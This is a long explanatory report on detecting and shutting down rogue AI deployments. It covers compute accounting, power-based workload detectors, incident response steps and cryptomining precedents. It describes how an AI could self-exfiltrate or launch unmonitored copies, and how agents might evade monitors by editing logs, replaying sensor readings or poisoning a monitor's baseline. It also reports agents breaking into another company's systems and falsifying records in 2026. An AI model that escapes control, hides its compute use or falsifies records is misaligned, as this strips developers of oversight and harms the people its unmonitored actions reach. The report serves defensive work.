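# Detecting and shutting down a rogue AI deployment after it has started

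## What a rogue deployment is and what stopping one involves

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without the safety measures their developer meant to apply. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works on a task over many steps. The agent writes and runs code, opens files, uses websites, and chooses its next step based on the results. Developers use software to monitor what agents do, limit what they can reach over the network, and require a person to approve some actions. A rogue deployment runs without these safeguards and may be inside the company that built the model or on someone else's computers.

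Most research on rogue AI deployments is about preventing them. As *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) points out, very little addresses what to do once an AI system is already operating outside human control. But the practical problems are familiar from computer security. People have to detect that something is running that shouldn't be, find out where it is, and turn it off so that it stays off.

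### The definition and the argument behind it

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described rogue deployments in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* in June 2024. The post defines safety measures as whatever a developer applies to every deployment of a model, whether for staff or customers, to prevent safety problems. Shlegeris gave three examples of deployments that lack these measures. In the first, an AI hacks its data centre and runs itself there while hiding this from its creators. In the second, an AI copies itself out and runs on servers that nobody monitors. In the third, a person steals the model and runs it in their own data centre.

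Under this definition, a deployment without the safeguards is rogue whoever removed them, whether a spy or an employee who skipped a safety step out of laziness. If an agent does damage while every safeguard is on, the safeguards have failed, but the deployment is not rogue. The developer at least knows where the agent runs and probably has a record of what it did.

Shlegeris singled these deployments out because starting one is much easier than causing a catastrophe. To gain global power, an AI not much more capable than a person would need to take a very large number of actions, and monitoring could catch any of them. If the AI already works on a machine that holds its own model, it might need only twenty lines of simple code to start a rogue deployment. After that, the AI acts without being monitored. If this argument holds, some time passes between the launch and the worst harm, and developers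 have to detect the deployment and shut it down in that time.

The weak point is the premise that great harm takes a lot of work. Redwood Research concedes one possible exception, an AI that sabotages the training of its successors in only a few actions, for example by tampering with their data. Shutting the agents down an hour later would not undo that damage. The premise also gets weaker as models improve, since a more capable agent needs fewer steps and less time to do the same work.

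### Inside the developer's systems or outside them

An internal rogue deployment runs on the developer's own machines. An agent that does AI research for the company might start one by using the company's computers to run an unmonitored copy of itself. Staff might also start one, from a careless engineer to a senior manager who wants the model's help in a power struggle. Outside hackers who break into the company but cannot get the model out might run it on the company's machines and use it remotely.

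An external rogue deployment runs on hardware that the developer does not control. Before it can start, a person or the AI itself must copy the model out of the developer's systems, which is called exfiltration. Whoever runs the copy can then train it further and remove its safety training.

Redwood Research argues that internal rogue deployments may be much harder to prevent than external ones but are easier to end, and this still seems right. A model is a very large file, so a simple limit on uploads could expose an attempt to copy it out, whereas an unapproved job running among thousands of approved ones doesn't have to get past such a limit. But the developer knows where its data centre is and can, at great expense, turn the whole of it off. With an external copy, the developer may not know where it is running or have any way to turn it off.

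Whether a developer can stop a model depends on where the model runs, which may not be where it does harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but the models behind them ran on OpenAI's own machines, so OpenAI could still stop them there.

### What running a model takes

A model needs resources to run, and each one leaves a trace and gives responders something to take away. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) examines these resources using published literature and interviews with security practitioners.

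The weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints. A forgotten checkpoint may work nearly as well for a rogue deployment as the finished model, so a company has to watch all of them. Loading or copying weights requires reading a lot of data, which storage systems can log. Responders can revoke permission to read the files, but they can't recall a copy that has already left the company's systems.

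Accelerators come next. These are the chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), on which developers train and run AI models. One cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier model needs at least eight to sixteen of them, which rules out an ordinary laptop. AI companies keep accelerators in clusters, groups of many computers that staff manage as one pool. A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, records who requested each job. Busy chips also draw power and report their load. A developer can therefore compare the computing the hardware did with the jobs people approved, which is called compute accounting, and investigate the residual, the computing left unexplained. Cutting off a rogue deployment is also simple here, because staff can cancel the job through the scheduler, or turn off the machine if they no longer trust the scheduler.

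An agent also needs a network connection to affect anything beyond its own machine. A company can log, restrict or block traffic leaving a controlled environment, which is called egress. Some agents need the network to reason, because they hold no weights and send each step to a model hosted by a cloud provider. The cybersecurity director called watching traffic to those providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". That is one practitioner's judgement, and it applies only to agents that use a hosted model, since a copy running on stolen weights sends the providers no traffic.

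Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system. An agent needs them to start jobs, read files, pay for servers or call a hosted model. Each use can leave a login record with the time and account name, and an account that suddenly opens things it never opened before is worth investigating. Revoking a credential takes minutes once somebody knows which one, but an agent that has been rogue for a while may hold several.

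Agents need memory for long tasks, so they leave files and databases behind. The operating system can also record what their programs do, in records that an agent that edits its own logs has trouble reaching.

Detection is harder than this suggests. Bollinger and colleagues admit that the literature describes the traces agents could leave but has little on how many escape routine deletion. Investigators also have to distinguish suspicious traces from ordinary ones. One security engineer they interviewed said of years of attempts to flag odd server behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that"; hand-compiled lists of known attack patterns worked better, but there are hardly any known patterns for rogue AI agents yet.

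### The steps of a response

Organisations have long had routines for dealing with intruders. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Gruetzemacher's scheme for AI incidents closely follows the previous edition. Responders have to notice the intrusion, trace it, decide how to respond, contain it, eradicate it and verify that it is gone. These steps overlap in practice, since a team will often disconnect one machine before it knows how many others are affected.

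Noticing an intrusion or rogue deployment ends its dwell time, the period between its start and its discovery. When this step fails, nothing seems out of the ordinary, because the monitoring has a gap or the alert goes unnoticed among thousands of others. Nelson and colleagues note that the signs of an incident may become more obvious as it goes on, but by then its scope may be much larger. They also tell organisations to take reports from outsiders seriously, since the first person to notice may be someone whose own systems are under attack.

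Tracing means working out where the agents run, which accounts they use and how they got started. Nelson and colleagues warn that responders who skip the search, or search only the machines they already suspect, can underestimate the incident and let it continue indefinitely elsewhere. In a rogue deployment, they might cancel one unapproved job and close the ticket while four others run under different names.

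Somebody then has to decide whether the evidence justifies a shutdown, which may mean losing work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, the decision falls to whoever is on call. A failure to shut down can then seem reasonable at the time, as when OpenAI staff investigated an alert on 27 June 2026 and advised that the agents' test run need not stop. Responders sometimes have reason to delay a shutdown so that they can watch an intruder and learn more. The US guidance allows this but warns that the intruder may use the delay to gain access to other systems.

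Containment stops a rogue deployment from acting further or spreading. Gruetzemacher would target what the AI depends on, especially data centres, networks and power, and accepts that the AI may survive in a contained state for the time being. This is sensible because responders can cut a network link long before they find all of the AI's files. Containment fails if the AI has already found substitutes for what responders take away. Somani and colleagues similarly warn that it may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

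Eradication goes further than containment and removes every running copy, stolen credential and means of return. Responders are tempted to stop early because containment is costly and the business wants its machines back. Gruetzemacher argues that if they relax containment before eradication is complete, they are back where they were before containment began. An adversarial AI might have left dormant copies on scattered devices that show no sign of their presence until they start running. Even a thorough clean-up covers only the weaknesses that people have found. For example, OpenAI repaired a compromised server on 5 and 6 July 2026, but from 8 July agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw in the same software.

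The last step, verification, is checking whether the agents are gone. A lack of activity is poor evidence that they are, because a copy could be dormant. Nelson and colleagues recommend that responders inspect restored systems for signs of compromise and fix the root causes before returning the systems to use. They add that responders may need to replace the hardware if the intruder is highly sophisticated and the full extent of its methods is unknown.

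### A simple timing model

The damage that a rogue deployment can do depends partly on how long it runs. That exposure, T, is the sum of three delays:

T = detection time + decision time + stopping time

Detection time, also called dwell time, runs from the start of the rogue deployment to its discovery. Decision time runs from discovery to the order to shut down, including any tracing needed before the decision. Stopping time runs from the order until the last copy is off. If the agents do not multiply, a day saved on any of the three reduces exposure by one day.

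If a rogue deployment copies itself, delay increases the number of copies to shut down. A copy here means one set of weights loaded on its own group of accelerators. If the number of copies doubles every d days, one copy becomes 2^(t/d) copies after t days. With daily doubling, there are 1,024 copies after ten days. Suppose the company took seven days to detect the deployment, two to decide and one to stop it. Had it decided at once, it would have faced 256 copies, so the two-day decision quadrupled the number. With doubling every two days, there would have been only 32 copies after the full ten days.

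These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured a doubling time for hostile AI agents in the real world, and growth would be smoothly exponential only if each copy found new hardware as easily as the one before.

Slow removal can fail outright because the copies may multiply faster than responders delete them. If copies double every day and responders then delete a share r of them, the total changes by a factor of 2(1 − r) each day, so it shrinks only if r is above one half. If a team deletes 40% of the copies daily, the total will still grow by 20% a day. If the team blocks the spread first, any deletion will reduce the total.

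Inside a lab, the number of free accelerators soon limits the growth. If 800 are idle and each copy needs eight, there is room for 100 copies, and daily doubling would reach that limit within a week. To grow further, the agents would have to take chips from approved jobs, and researchers notice when their experiments slow down or vanish. Redwood Research considers a deployment that uses most of a data centre without the staff noticing, but that scenario assumes the AI has completely compromised the data centre, and presumably its records too. Outside the lab, the limit is whatever hardware the agents can rent or steal, which is far harder to estimate.

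Even a small rogue deployment can be dangerous. The same post describes one with ten GPUs for one hour. It would not have time to multiply, but it could take thousands of unmonitored actions in search of a way to set up a longer-lasting deployment. A weekly review of the records is too infrequent to stop a deployment that brief.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that some incidents may move faster than people can decide. For accidental loss of control, the paper proposes automatic circuit-breakers, modelled on the halts that stop trading when a stock market plunges. For an AI that works against its operators, Gruetzemacher prefers deliberate, authorised escalation, which is understandable when the measure is a national network shutdown. But this means using the slowest decision process against the opponent that adapts fastest. The case for automation looks stronger for a single cluster, where cancelling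 the wrong job may waste no more than some hours of computing.

There is little evidence of how long the three delays last in practice. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues could not test their methods against real incidents of the kind they had in mind, because nobody had confirmed one. The best evidence comes from the events of that summer and from older cases in which other kinds of software took over people's machines. Such different cases can be compared by how somebody noticed the problem and what it took to stop it.

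## Compute accounting: checking what a cluster ran against what people ordered

Agents can't run a model without occupying chips, even if they can hide what they write to each other. A developer usually knows how many chips it has, so it can use compute accounting to find chip-hours that don't belong to any approved job.

Most published work on the method concerns treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an inspector who checks that declared uses account for a high fraction of an operator's AI computing. If the fraction is high enough, the operator can't have done anything large in secret on those clusters. That inspector distrusts the company, whereas a company looking for a rogue deployment is investigating its own machines. Its staff can open every log and ask any colleague what a job was for, which a foreign inspector could not do, but the rogue agents may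 have edited some of those logs.

### From a list of chips to a residual

Staff start with a list of every accelerator the company owns or rents, with its serial number, the server that holds it, and whether it is in service, under repair or in storage. A chip missing from the list can run anything without adding to the residual, so the list should come from purchase records and a physical count. A network scan finds only the machines that respond to it. Treaty researchers treat missing hardware as a separate problem, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes recording all of a data centre's outside traffic, leaves it out of scope.

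The scheduler's records give each job's machines, its start and end times, and the account that requested it. Calculating the chip-hours each job used is simple arithmetic if no jobs share chips. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) describes a training cluster where each job has exclusive use of its GPUs and no two large jobs share a server. If jobs share chips, staff have to estimate how much of each hour to assign to each job.

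A scheduler lists only the jobs that went through it. To find other jobs, staff need hardware readings, such as how busy each chip was, how much memory was in use and how much power the server drew. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests counting chip-hours with electricity meters on the unit that distributes power to each server. The provider's bill is a similar check for rented machines, because the provider charges for the hours no matter who started the job.

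Model-serving logs can reveal rogue agents that don't appear as jobs in the scheduler. A serving system keeps a model loaded and answers requests from many users, so the scheduler may show a single approved job that has run for weeks. Rogue agents can send requests to that model without starting a job of their own. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026) describes two ways a rogue instance might get compute. It might have its own accelerators, or it might be a client with specially privileged access to a model that is already running. To catch such a client, staff have to match requests to accounts and accounts to people.

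Staff can now try to match every accelerator-hour to an approved job and a named person. Suppose the scheduler lists an eight-chip server as idle from two until six in the morning, but its power meter shows it close to full load. Those 32 accelerator-hours belong in the residual. Hours logged under an engineer's account also belong there if the engineer never started the job. Staff have to ask the engineer, because a job started with a stolen credential looks complete in the scheduler's records. Hours attributed to idle or broken machines need a check too, and a power reading can confirm that a machine was doing nothing.

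Most of the residual will probably come from faulty meters, clocks that disagree, and jobs that engineers started by hand during an outage. Fixing these problems shrinks the residual and makes anything left easier to see. Staff should look first at gaps that last, because 40 accelerators that are busy every night without an owner are more worrying than 400 that were busy once, during a test of the cooling system.

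### A worked example

Take a company with 100,000 accelerators, which provide 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. If staff can explain 99.5% of those hours, the residual is 12,000 hours, equal to 500 accelerators running all day. If one copy of the model needs eight accelerators, there is room for 62 copies. A served model works on many requests at once, so suppose that each copy can run 50 agents. The residual could then hold about 3,100 agents. In general:

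agents = accelerators × residual ÷ accelerators per copy × agents per copy

Every input here is an assumption. Eight accelerators per copy is the low end of the practitioner's estimate of 8 to 16 given earlier, and a very large model might need more. The assumed 50 agents per copy depends on the model, the length of the tasks and how fast the agents have to work. The table varies the residual and then shows a more cautious case, in which each copy needs 16 accelerators and runs 10 agents.

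| Residual | Accelerators running all day | Copies at 8 accelerators each | Agents at 50 per copy | Agents at 16 accelerators and 10 agents per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 12 | 600 | 60 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 62 | 3,100 | 310 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 250 | 12,500 | 1,250 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,250 | 62,500 | 6,250 |

These are upper limits, since they count the whole residual as rogue. Still, in the cautious case, a residual that most accountants would consider excellent is enough compute to run 310 agents.

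According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data centre operator can show it is complying mainly by arguing that too few unverified chip-hours remain to carry out a violation. That works when the violation is a huge training run, but a rogue deployment can need far less compute. One copy of a model running all day uses 192 accelerator-hours, or 0.008% of the total in the example. The rogue deployment Redwood Research describes, with ten GPUs for one hour, would use about 0.0004%. No company will get its residual low enough to rule out deployments this small.

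Comparing the two records for each server can still find them, because ten chips at full load on servers that the scheduler lists as idle are as conspicuous in a cluster of 100,000 as in a cluster of 100. Managers can use the percentage to estimate how much could be hidden, but they shouldn't rely on it to detect a rogue deployment.

### How much time goes unexplained in an ordinary cluster

Staff can use a well-run scheduler's records to explain nearly all the hours in which jobs held chips, which leaves a small residual. The residual is much larger when they check whether each chip did the work its job was supposed to need, because real clusters waste a lot of time.

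The waste is worst in universities. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) reports several months of monitoring on a research cluster with 319 GPUs. Half of the jobs used less than 5% of the chips' main computing units on average, and over 70% used less than a fifth of the memory. The chips had plenty of room for something else to run alongside the approved work, and the scheduler's records would still have shown an owner for every hour.

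*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) examines a related kind of waste, in which a chip sits idle while a job still holds it. Its data come from 756 GPUs in an academic AI cluster, with readings every second for 31 days. According to the paper, this cluster isn't representative of industry, where many systems are more specialised.

*SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organisation used to develop language models. Jobs that ran on 17 to 32 servers had a median utilisation of 98.4% and spent only 1.1% of their time in low-utilisation states. Small jobs were far more numerous and mostly ran at low utilisation, but they took up only a few per cent of the occupied GPU time. A frontier developer's largest training runs probably resemble the big jobs here. If so, those runs have little spare capacity, and staff should check the many small experiments most carefully.

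Completely idle chips are easier to account for, and a rogue deployment can't easily use all of them. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of production clusters at the Chinese company Alibaba, where the idle GPUs were scattered across machines, lacked matching CPUs, didn't meet rules about network distance or sat in users' reservations. A model that needs eight closely linked chips can't just run on eight idle ones in different racks. Reserved chips are more of a concern, because the records show a user with a right to them and nobody expects anyone else to want them.

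Failed jobs add more noise. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers 1,445,119 jobs that users submitted to GPU servers over two and a half years. About three quarters succeeded, and roughly 366,000 did not. The study tied only 4,322 of those failures to GPU errors. An investigator can't treat a failed job as suspicious when there are hundreds a day. The scheduler still records who submitted each one, so its hours stay out of the residual, but there may be no finished result to show what those hours were for.

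Slow jobs are a bigger problem when comparing hours with results. In large training runs, all the chips wait for the slowest at every step. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU training cluster, cites a production study in which such delays wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. Another study it cites found that 59% of large training jobs had slow components, with an average delay of about 35%. Operators of the 504-GPU cluster had no tools to measure the speed of each training step, and they identified slow servers only after noticing that one session ran slower than another. A process that took a little computing power from a job on that cluster would have looked like another slow server.

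The 10.4% is about twenty times the residual in the worked example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* shows how this kind of loss enters the sums. One of its methods estimates the chip-hours that a job should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into the model's own calculations. It can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. Suppose a job runs on 1,000 accelerators for a day and achieves 40%, but the inspector assumes 50%. By the formula, the job should have needed only 19,200 of its 24,000 accelerator-hours, so the other 4,800, or 20%, look unexplained even though nothing else ran. If the inspector assumes 40% and the job actually achieves 50%, other work could use a fifth of the time without causing a discrepancy.

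The same paper offers two alternatives. Inspectors can estimate the operations from the chips' power draw, but the relation between power and operations changes with temperature, clock speed and the kind of work. Or they can check whether each hour's physical readings have the pattern expected of the approved job. The second method avoids guessing at efficiency, and much of the recent experimental work is on it.

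Mislabelled work is harder to judge, and there seems to be no published estimate of how often staff file a job under the wrong project or purpose. A company could measure this by sampling. If staff check 300 randomly chosen jobs and find that all of them did what their labels described, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of jobs are mislabelled. They should choose the sample by accelerator-hours, or it will consist almost entirely of tiny jobs. The rate of honest mistakes matters because a rogue job with a wrong label is harder to notice when wrong labels are common.

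### Recognising work from power and hardware readings

A job's label can be checked against its physical effects, such as the power it draws. Training changes a model's weights, while inference uses the model to produce answers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a finding that training came within about 3% of its power limit because many chips peaked together, while inference stayed about 21% below its limit. Average power alone isn't enough to identify a job, though. In *Minos* (2026), a language model answering prompts had power spikes throughout its run, while a scientific program on the same type of chip stayed near idle except for rare, very large bursts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling.

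In April 2026 that paper also noted that nobody had systematically tested such methods against people who disguise their work. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They trained a program to decide whether a chip is training a model, using nine readings, taken a second apart, from chips' built-in sensors, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models and 162 kinds of work. The program was right 98.2% of the time, but only 43% to 87% of the time on the hardest disguised work, which was of a kind missing from its training data.

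It also wrongly flagged 3.06% of the runs that were not training. At that rate, a cluster with 1,000 inference jobs a day would produce about 31 false alarms, which a small team could check, but a cluster with 100,000 would produce about 3,000. Accuracy also depended on the hardware used to train the program. It usually stayed above 90% when a program trained on one data-centre GPU was used on another, but often fell below 50% when a program trained on consumer GPUs was used on data-centre ones.

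Built-in sensors have a more basic weakness, which is that whoever controls the software that reads them can report false values. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that had not been used to build it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when no examples of that disguise had been used to build it. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule for a brief dip in power that occurs when training updates the weights. The disguises cut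 training speed by 28% to 69%.

These detectors need examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor that learns only what approved work looks like and flags everything else. This suits compute accounting better, because a developer knows what it approved but can't list everything a rogue agent might do. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 and fitted a model to idle time and ordinary inference. Over a day of test recordings, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with approved inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

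One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip, but at that rate a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one alarm, and a company could reduce the number by acting only when all eight chips in a server raise an alarm together. Still, a result from one GPU may not carry over to a cluster. The AI model in Kimpson's experiment was also tiny, with 168 million parameters, and ran on that one chip, while frontier models run on many chips that constantly exchange data.

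A meter for the whole building would be much cheaper than 100,000 probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm of a large training run, in which chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. In five-minute samples, the method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, it was tested only on simulated power readings, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. The simulation gave nine tenths of the peak power to one main job and included several smaller training runs, each with just over 1% of the power, in the normal background. The method would therefore overlook a group as small as the 500 accelerators in the worked example, even if they were training a model.

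All four experiments tried to detect hidden training, because that is what most treaty proposals would restrict, but a rogue deployment may not be training anything. Rogue agents that write code or search a network use inference, as do the company's customers and staff. Detecting inference on an inference server therefore confirms that the server is running the expected type of workload, but doesn't show who is using the model.

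These readings are more useful on machines that should be doing something other than inference. In one of Kimpson's tests, a monitor trained only on inference signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Unapproved inference should likewise stand out on a chip that is supposed to be idle, and a basic power meter may be enough to detect it. Detection is harder when a chip assigned to serve one model secretly serves another, or serves the same model to someone else. In those cases, the serving logs matter more than the electrical current.

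### Why some measurements should come from outside the machine

Compute accounting doesn't detect unauthorized work inside an approved job. If a person approves 64 accelerators for an experiment and an agent uses some of that time for its own purposes, all the hours are still recorded under the experiment, so the gap between the compute used and the compute people ordered doesn't change. People have hidden cryptocurrency mining on research clusters, and an agent could do something similar inside a job that it legitimately controls. Compute accounting can narrow the search, but to find this kind of misuse, staff have to check what the job produced, which programs it ran and whether it took longer than similar jobs.

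An agent with full control of a server may be able to change the server's logs, usage readings and list of running programs so that all three show an idle machine. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that software could even replay old readings from approved work while hidden work is running. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents this, and their results hold only if it does. Agents at OpenAI did falsify records in 2026.

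Independent measurements help because the agent has to make more records agree, including some it can't reach. Changing a server's log doesn't affect a power meter in the rack, a network switch with separate passwords or the cloud provider's bill. In Kimpson's experiment, the operator controls all the software on the GPU but can't touch the probe. An AI that has taken over a server is in much the same position, unless it can persuade a person to unplug something. This protection is lost if the agent can edit the database that stores the meter's readings, so the readings need separate storage and credentials.

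Where staff place the meters also matters. If each accelerator draws 700 watts, the 500 in the worked example draw 350 kilowatts, or 0.5% of the full cluster's 70 megawatts. Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day while training Llama 3, so a 0.5% difference could easily go unnoticed in a building's total. On a single server, the difference between idle and busy is large. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a few standard meters can cover a whole data centre, but measuring each chip precisely may require changes to the server's design. Server or rack meters look like the sensible compromise for a developer checking its own machines.

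Some researchers propose measuring compute use inside the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes counting clock cycles or other signs of activity in hardware that can prove where a report came from. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes receipts for each piece of work, which should add up to the data centre's total capacity. A receipt might also show that a model ran with particular automated oversight switched on, which would come close to checking directly whether a deployment is rogue. This is still a proposal and would need chips that support it.

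*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which gives another independent record. This requires far fewer devices than metering every chip because the traffic passes through one connection. Rogue agents that work only on files inside the building would leave little trace in the traffic, so these records can add to compute accounting but can't replace it.

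An outside meter may treat a rogue deployment as normal if the deployment is already running when staff record the meter's baseline. Kimpson's monitor learns what normal work looks like from such a baseline, and an operator could run forbidden work during the recording. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of approved work made the monitor miss one hidden training run completely. Testing the monitor with obvious training didn't reveal the fault, because the monitor still caught that. Developers should therefore record normal work on freshly installed machines that agents have not yet used.

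### What developers have disclosed about internal use

In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that compute suitable for running models is extremely valuable, and that many of its employees do work that could lead them to notice unwanted accelerator use and ask about it. It added that a "moderate number" might notice large volumes of unwanted traffic from a privileged client. Anthropic rated this only a weak mitigating factor against a lasting rogue deployment. It made nearly the same argument, with the same rating, in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview.

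That rating seems right. Researchers who are waiting for chips have good reason to complain when some go missing, and relying on them costs the company nothing. But they are more likely to notice the loss of 5,000 accelerators than of 50, and they may not notice at all if the agents use time that approved jobs leave idle. Neither statement gives a residual or describes a routine in which staff match every accelerator-hour to a job and a person.

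According to the 2025 report, Anthropic also believed that a model would find it very difficult to start a long-running process that didn't routinely become visible to the user whose permissions the model had used. This is the named-person check from the accounting method, and it fails if the user ignores the process or if the account belongs to a program that nobody watches. Anthropic also ran an informal and very small trial with a version of Opus 4 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The model could do little towards setting up a rogue deployment without setting off security tools. Models have become much more capable since then, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones.

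Both reports put deployments that last less than a few days in a different risk category from persistent ones. The distinction makes sense for compute accounting too, since staff have more chances to find a gap that recurs every day. In April 2026 Anthropic added that a long-running agent would have to get past future safeguards as well as present ones. This is reassuring only if the company improves its monitoring faster than the agent learns to avoid it.

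Outsiders have proposed more formal systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends written rules on who may use a company's most advanced internal models and under what conditions. A dedicated team would enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review, and a separate board would oversee it. Compute accounting would fit well here, because the rules would supply the list of approved uses and the team would have a reason to investigate any compute those uses didn't explain. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge a significant information gap about how companies organise their internal use of AI, so it is hard to tell how far any developer is from such a system.

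Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues discuss what companies should report about these risks, in light of new laws in California and New York, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They point out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. A developer could include its residual in such a report, along with the share of accelerators that have independent meters. Without that share, a low residual might only mean that the agents keep consistent records.

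## Unauthorised mining jobs, on research clusters and by Alibaba's ROME agent

Cryptocurrency mining is the best-recorded kind of unexplained workload on large clusters. Miners earn digital coins by having computers work through a long series of numerical puzzles. The hardware and electricity can easily cost more than the coins are worth, so mining is much more attractive when somebody else pays. People with accounts on research clusters realised this early, as did hackers.

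An unauthorised mining job resembles a rogue deployment in that it uses chips without permission, has to contact the outside world, and is usually run by someone who wants it to go unnoticed. But mining software is simple and doesn't change its behaviour when administrators get close to finding it, so it is fairly easy to catch. The known cases also probably make detection look better than it is, because they include only the miners that somebody caught. Others may have run for months and stopped by themselves.

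### Miners on research computers

In its March 2014 *Semiannual Report to Congress*, the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) described a researcher who had mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. It valued the computing at over $150,000 and the bitcoins at $8,000 to $10,000. According to the OIG's *Closeout Memorandum* on the case, the researcher was an authorised user who mined with time allocated to NSF projects. One centre noticed odd behaviour in his account on a weekend, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. Staff cut the connection immediately and considered whether somebody had stolen the account, but the researcher told them he had started the processes himself.

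He said he was running tests, but neither university had authorised any. Both reported that he may have tried to hide his activity, for example by reaching one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe. He lost access to every NSF-funded supercomputer. In September 2014 NSF OIG recommended barring him from government awards for three years, though it didn't have enough evidence to establish criminal intent. The two reports to Congress don't include how long he mined.

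Harvard found a mining operation on its Odyssey cluster in February 2014. A member of the university had set it up to compete in a contest for mining dogecoin, another digital currency, and it was "consuming significant resources", according to an official's email quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation*. Staff found it while investigating "unexpected behavior". The technology news site Softpedia reported that Odyssey had 14,000 processor cores and that Harvard didn't examine the code people ran on it. Harvard permanently banned the person from its research computing, and officials declined to discuss the incident further, so how long the mining lasted is unknown here too.

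The duration of unauthorised mining at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is known because the case went to court. CSIRO hired a contractor in January 2018 to archive data and support software. According to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*, he ran 2,903 command scripts on two high-performance computers and mined A$9,422 of cryptocurrency in just over a month. The investigation began after CSIRO noticed and reported a "serious impairment" of its systems, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). Police searched the contractor's home in March 2018, and he admitted his guilt almost immediately. He received a 15-month sentence to serve in the community.

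All three people had genuine access, so a check that only matched jobs to account names might have found nothing wrong. At CSIRO, the mining also slowed the machines, and a contractor who had used less computing might have gone undetected for longer. The coins were worth only about 5% to 12% of what the computing cost. Someone who doesn't pay for the chips can ignore that loss, so staff shouldn't rule out a use of their chips because it looks wasteful.

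In May 2020, outsiders used stolen credentials to break into supercomputers across Europe. The security team at EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, found that a group was moving between academic data centres to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, according to Duo's *Supercomputer Sites Still Struggling After Attacks*. The group used some machines for mining and others to relay traffic. In at least one case, the mining ran only at night to avoid detection.

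It is unclear how many of the break-ins involved mining. Duo distinguishes the attacks that installed mining software from those that installed only a backdoor, and SecurityWeek quotes EGI's team as unsure whether its two incidents were connected. An EGI statement (2020) mentions mining software only "in some instances". The University of Edinburgh took its ARCHER supercomputer offline and said reports linking the incident to mining were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, also doubts that mining was the motive and suspects it may have been camouflage. If so, a team that stopped investigating after finding a miner would have missed the main intrusion.

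Whatever the intruders wanted, ARCHER and Bath have the most detailed records of how staff discovered and removed them. The *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) says that ARCHER's supplier, Cray/HPE, recognised traces of an attack that another site had warned it about. ARCHER was offline from 11 to 21 May. Staff reset every user's password and login key, changed the administrators' credentials, restored local files to their state before the break-in and scanned the other files. Users' self-service requests rose from 226 in April to 2,476 in May, mostly because everyone had to replace their credentials.

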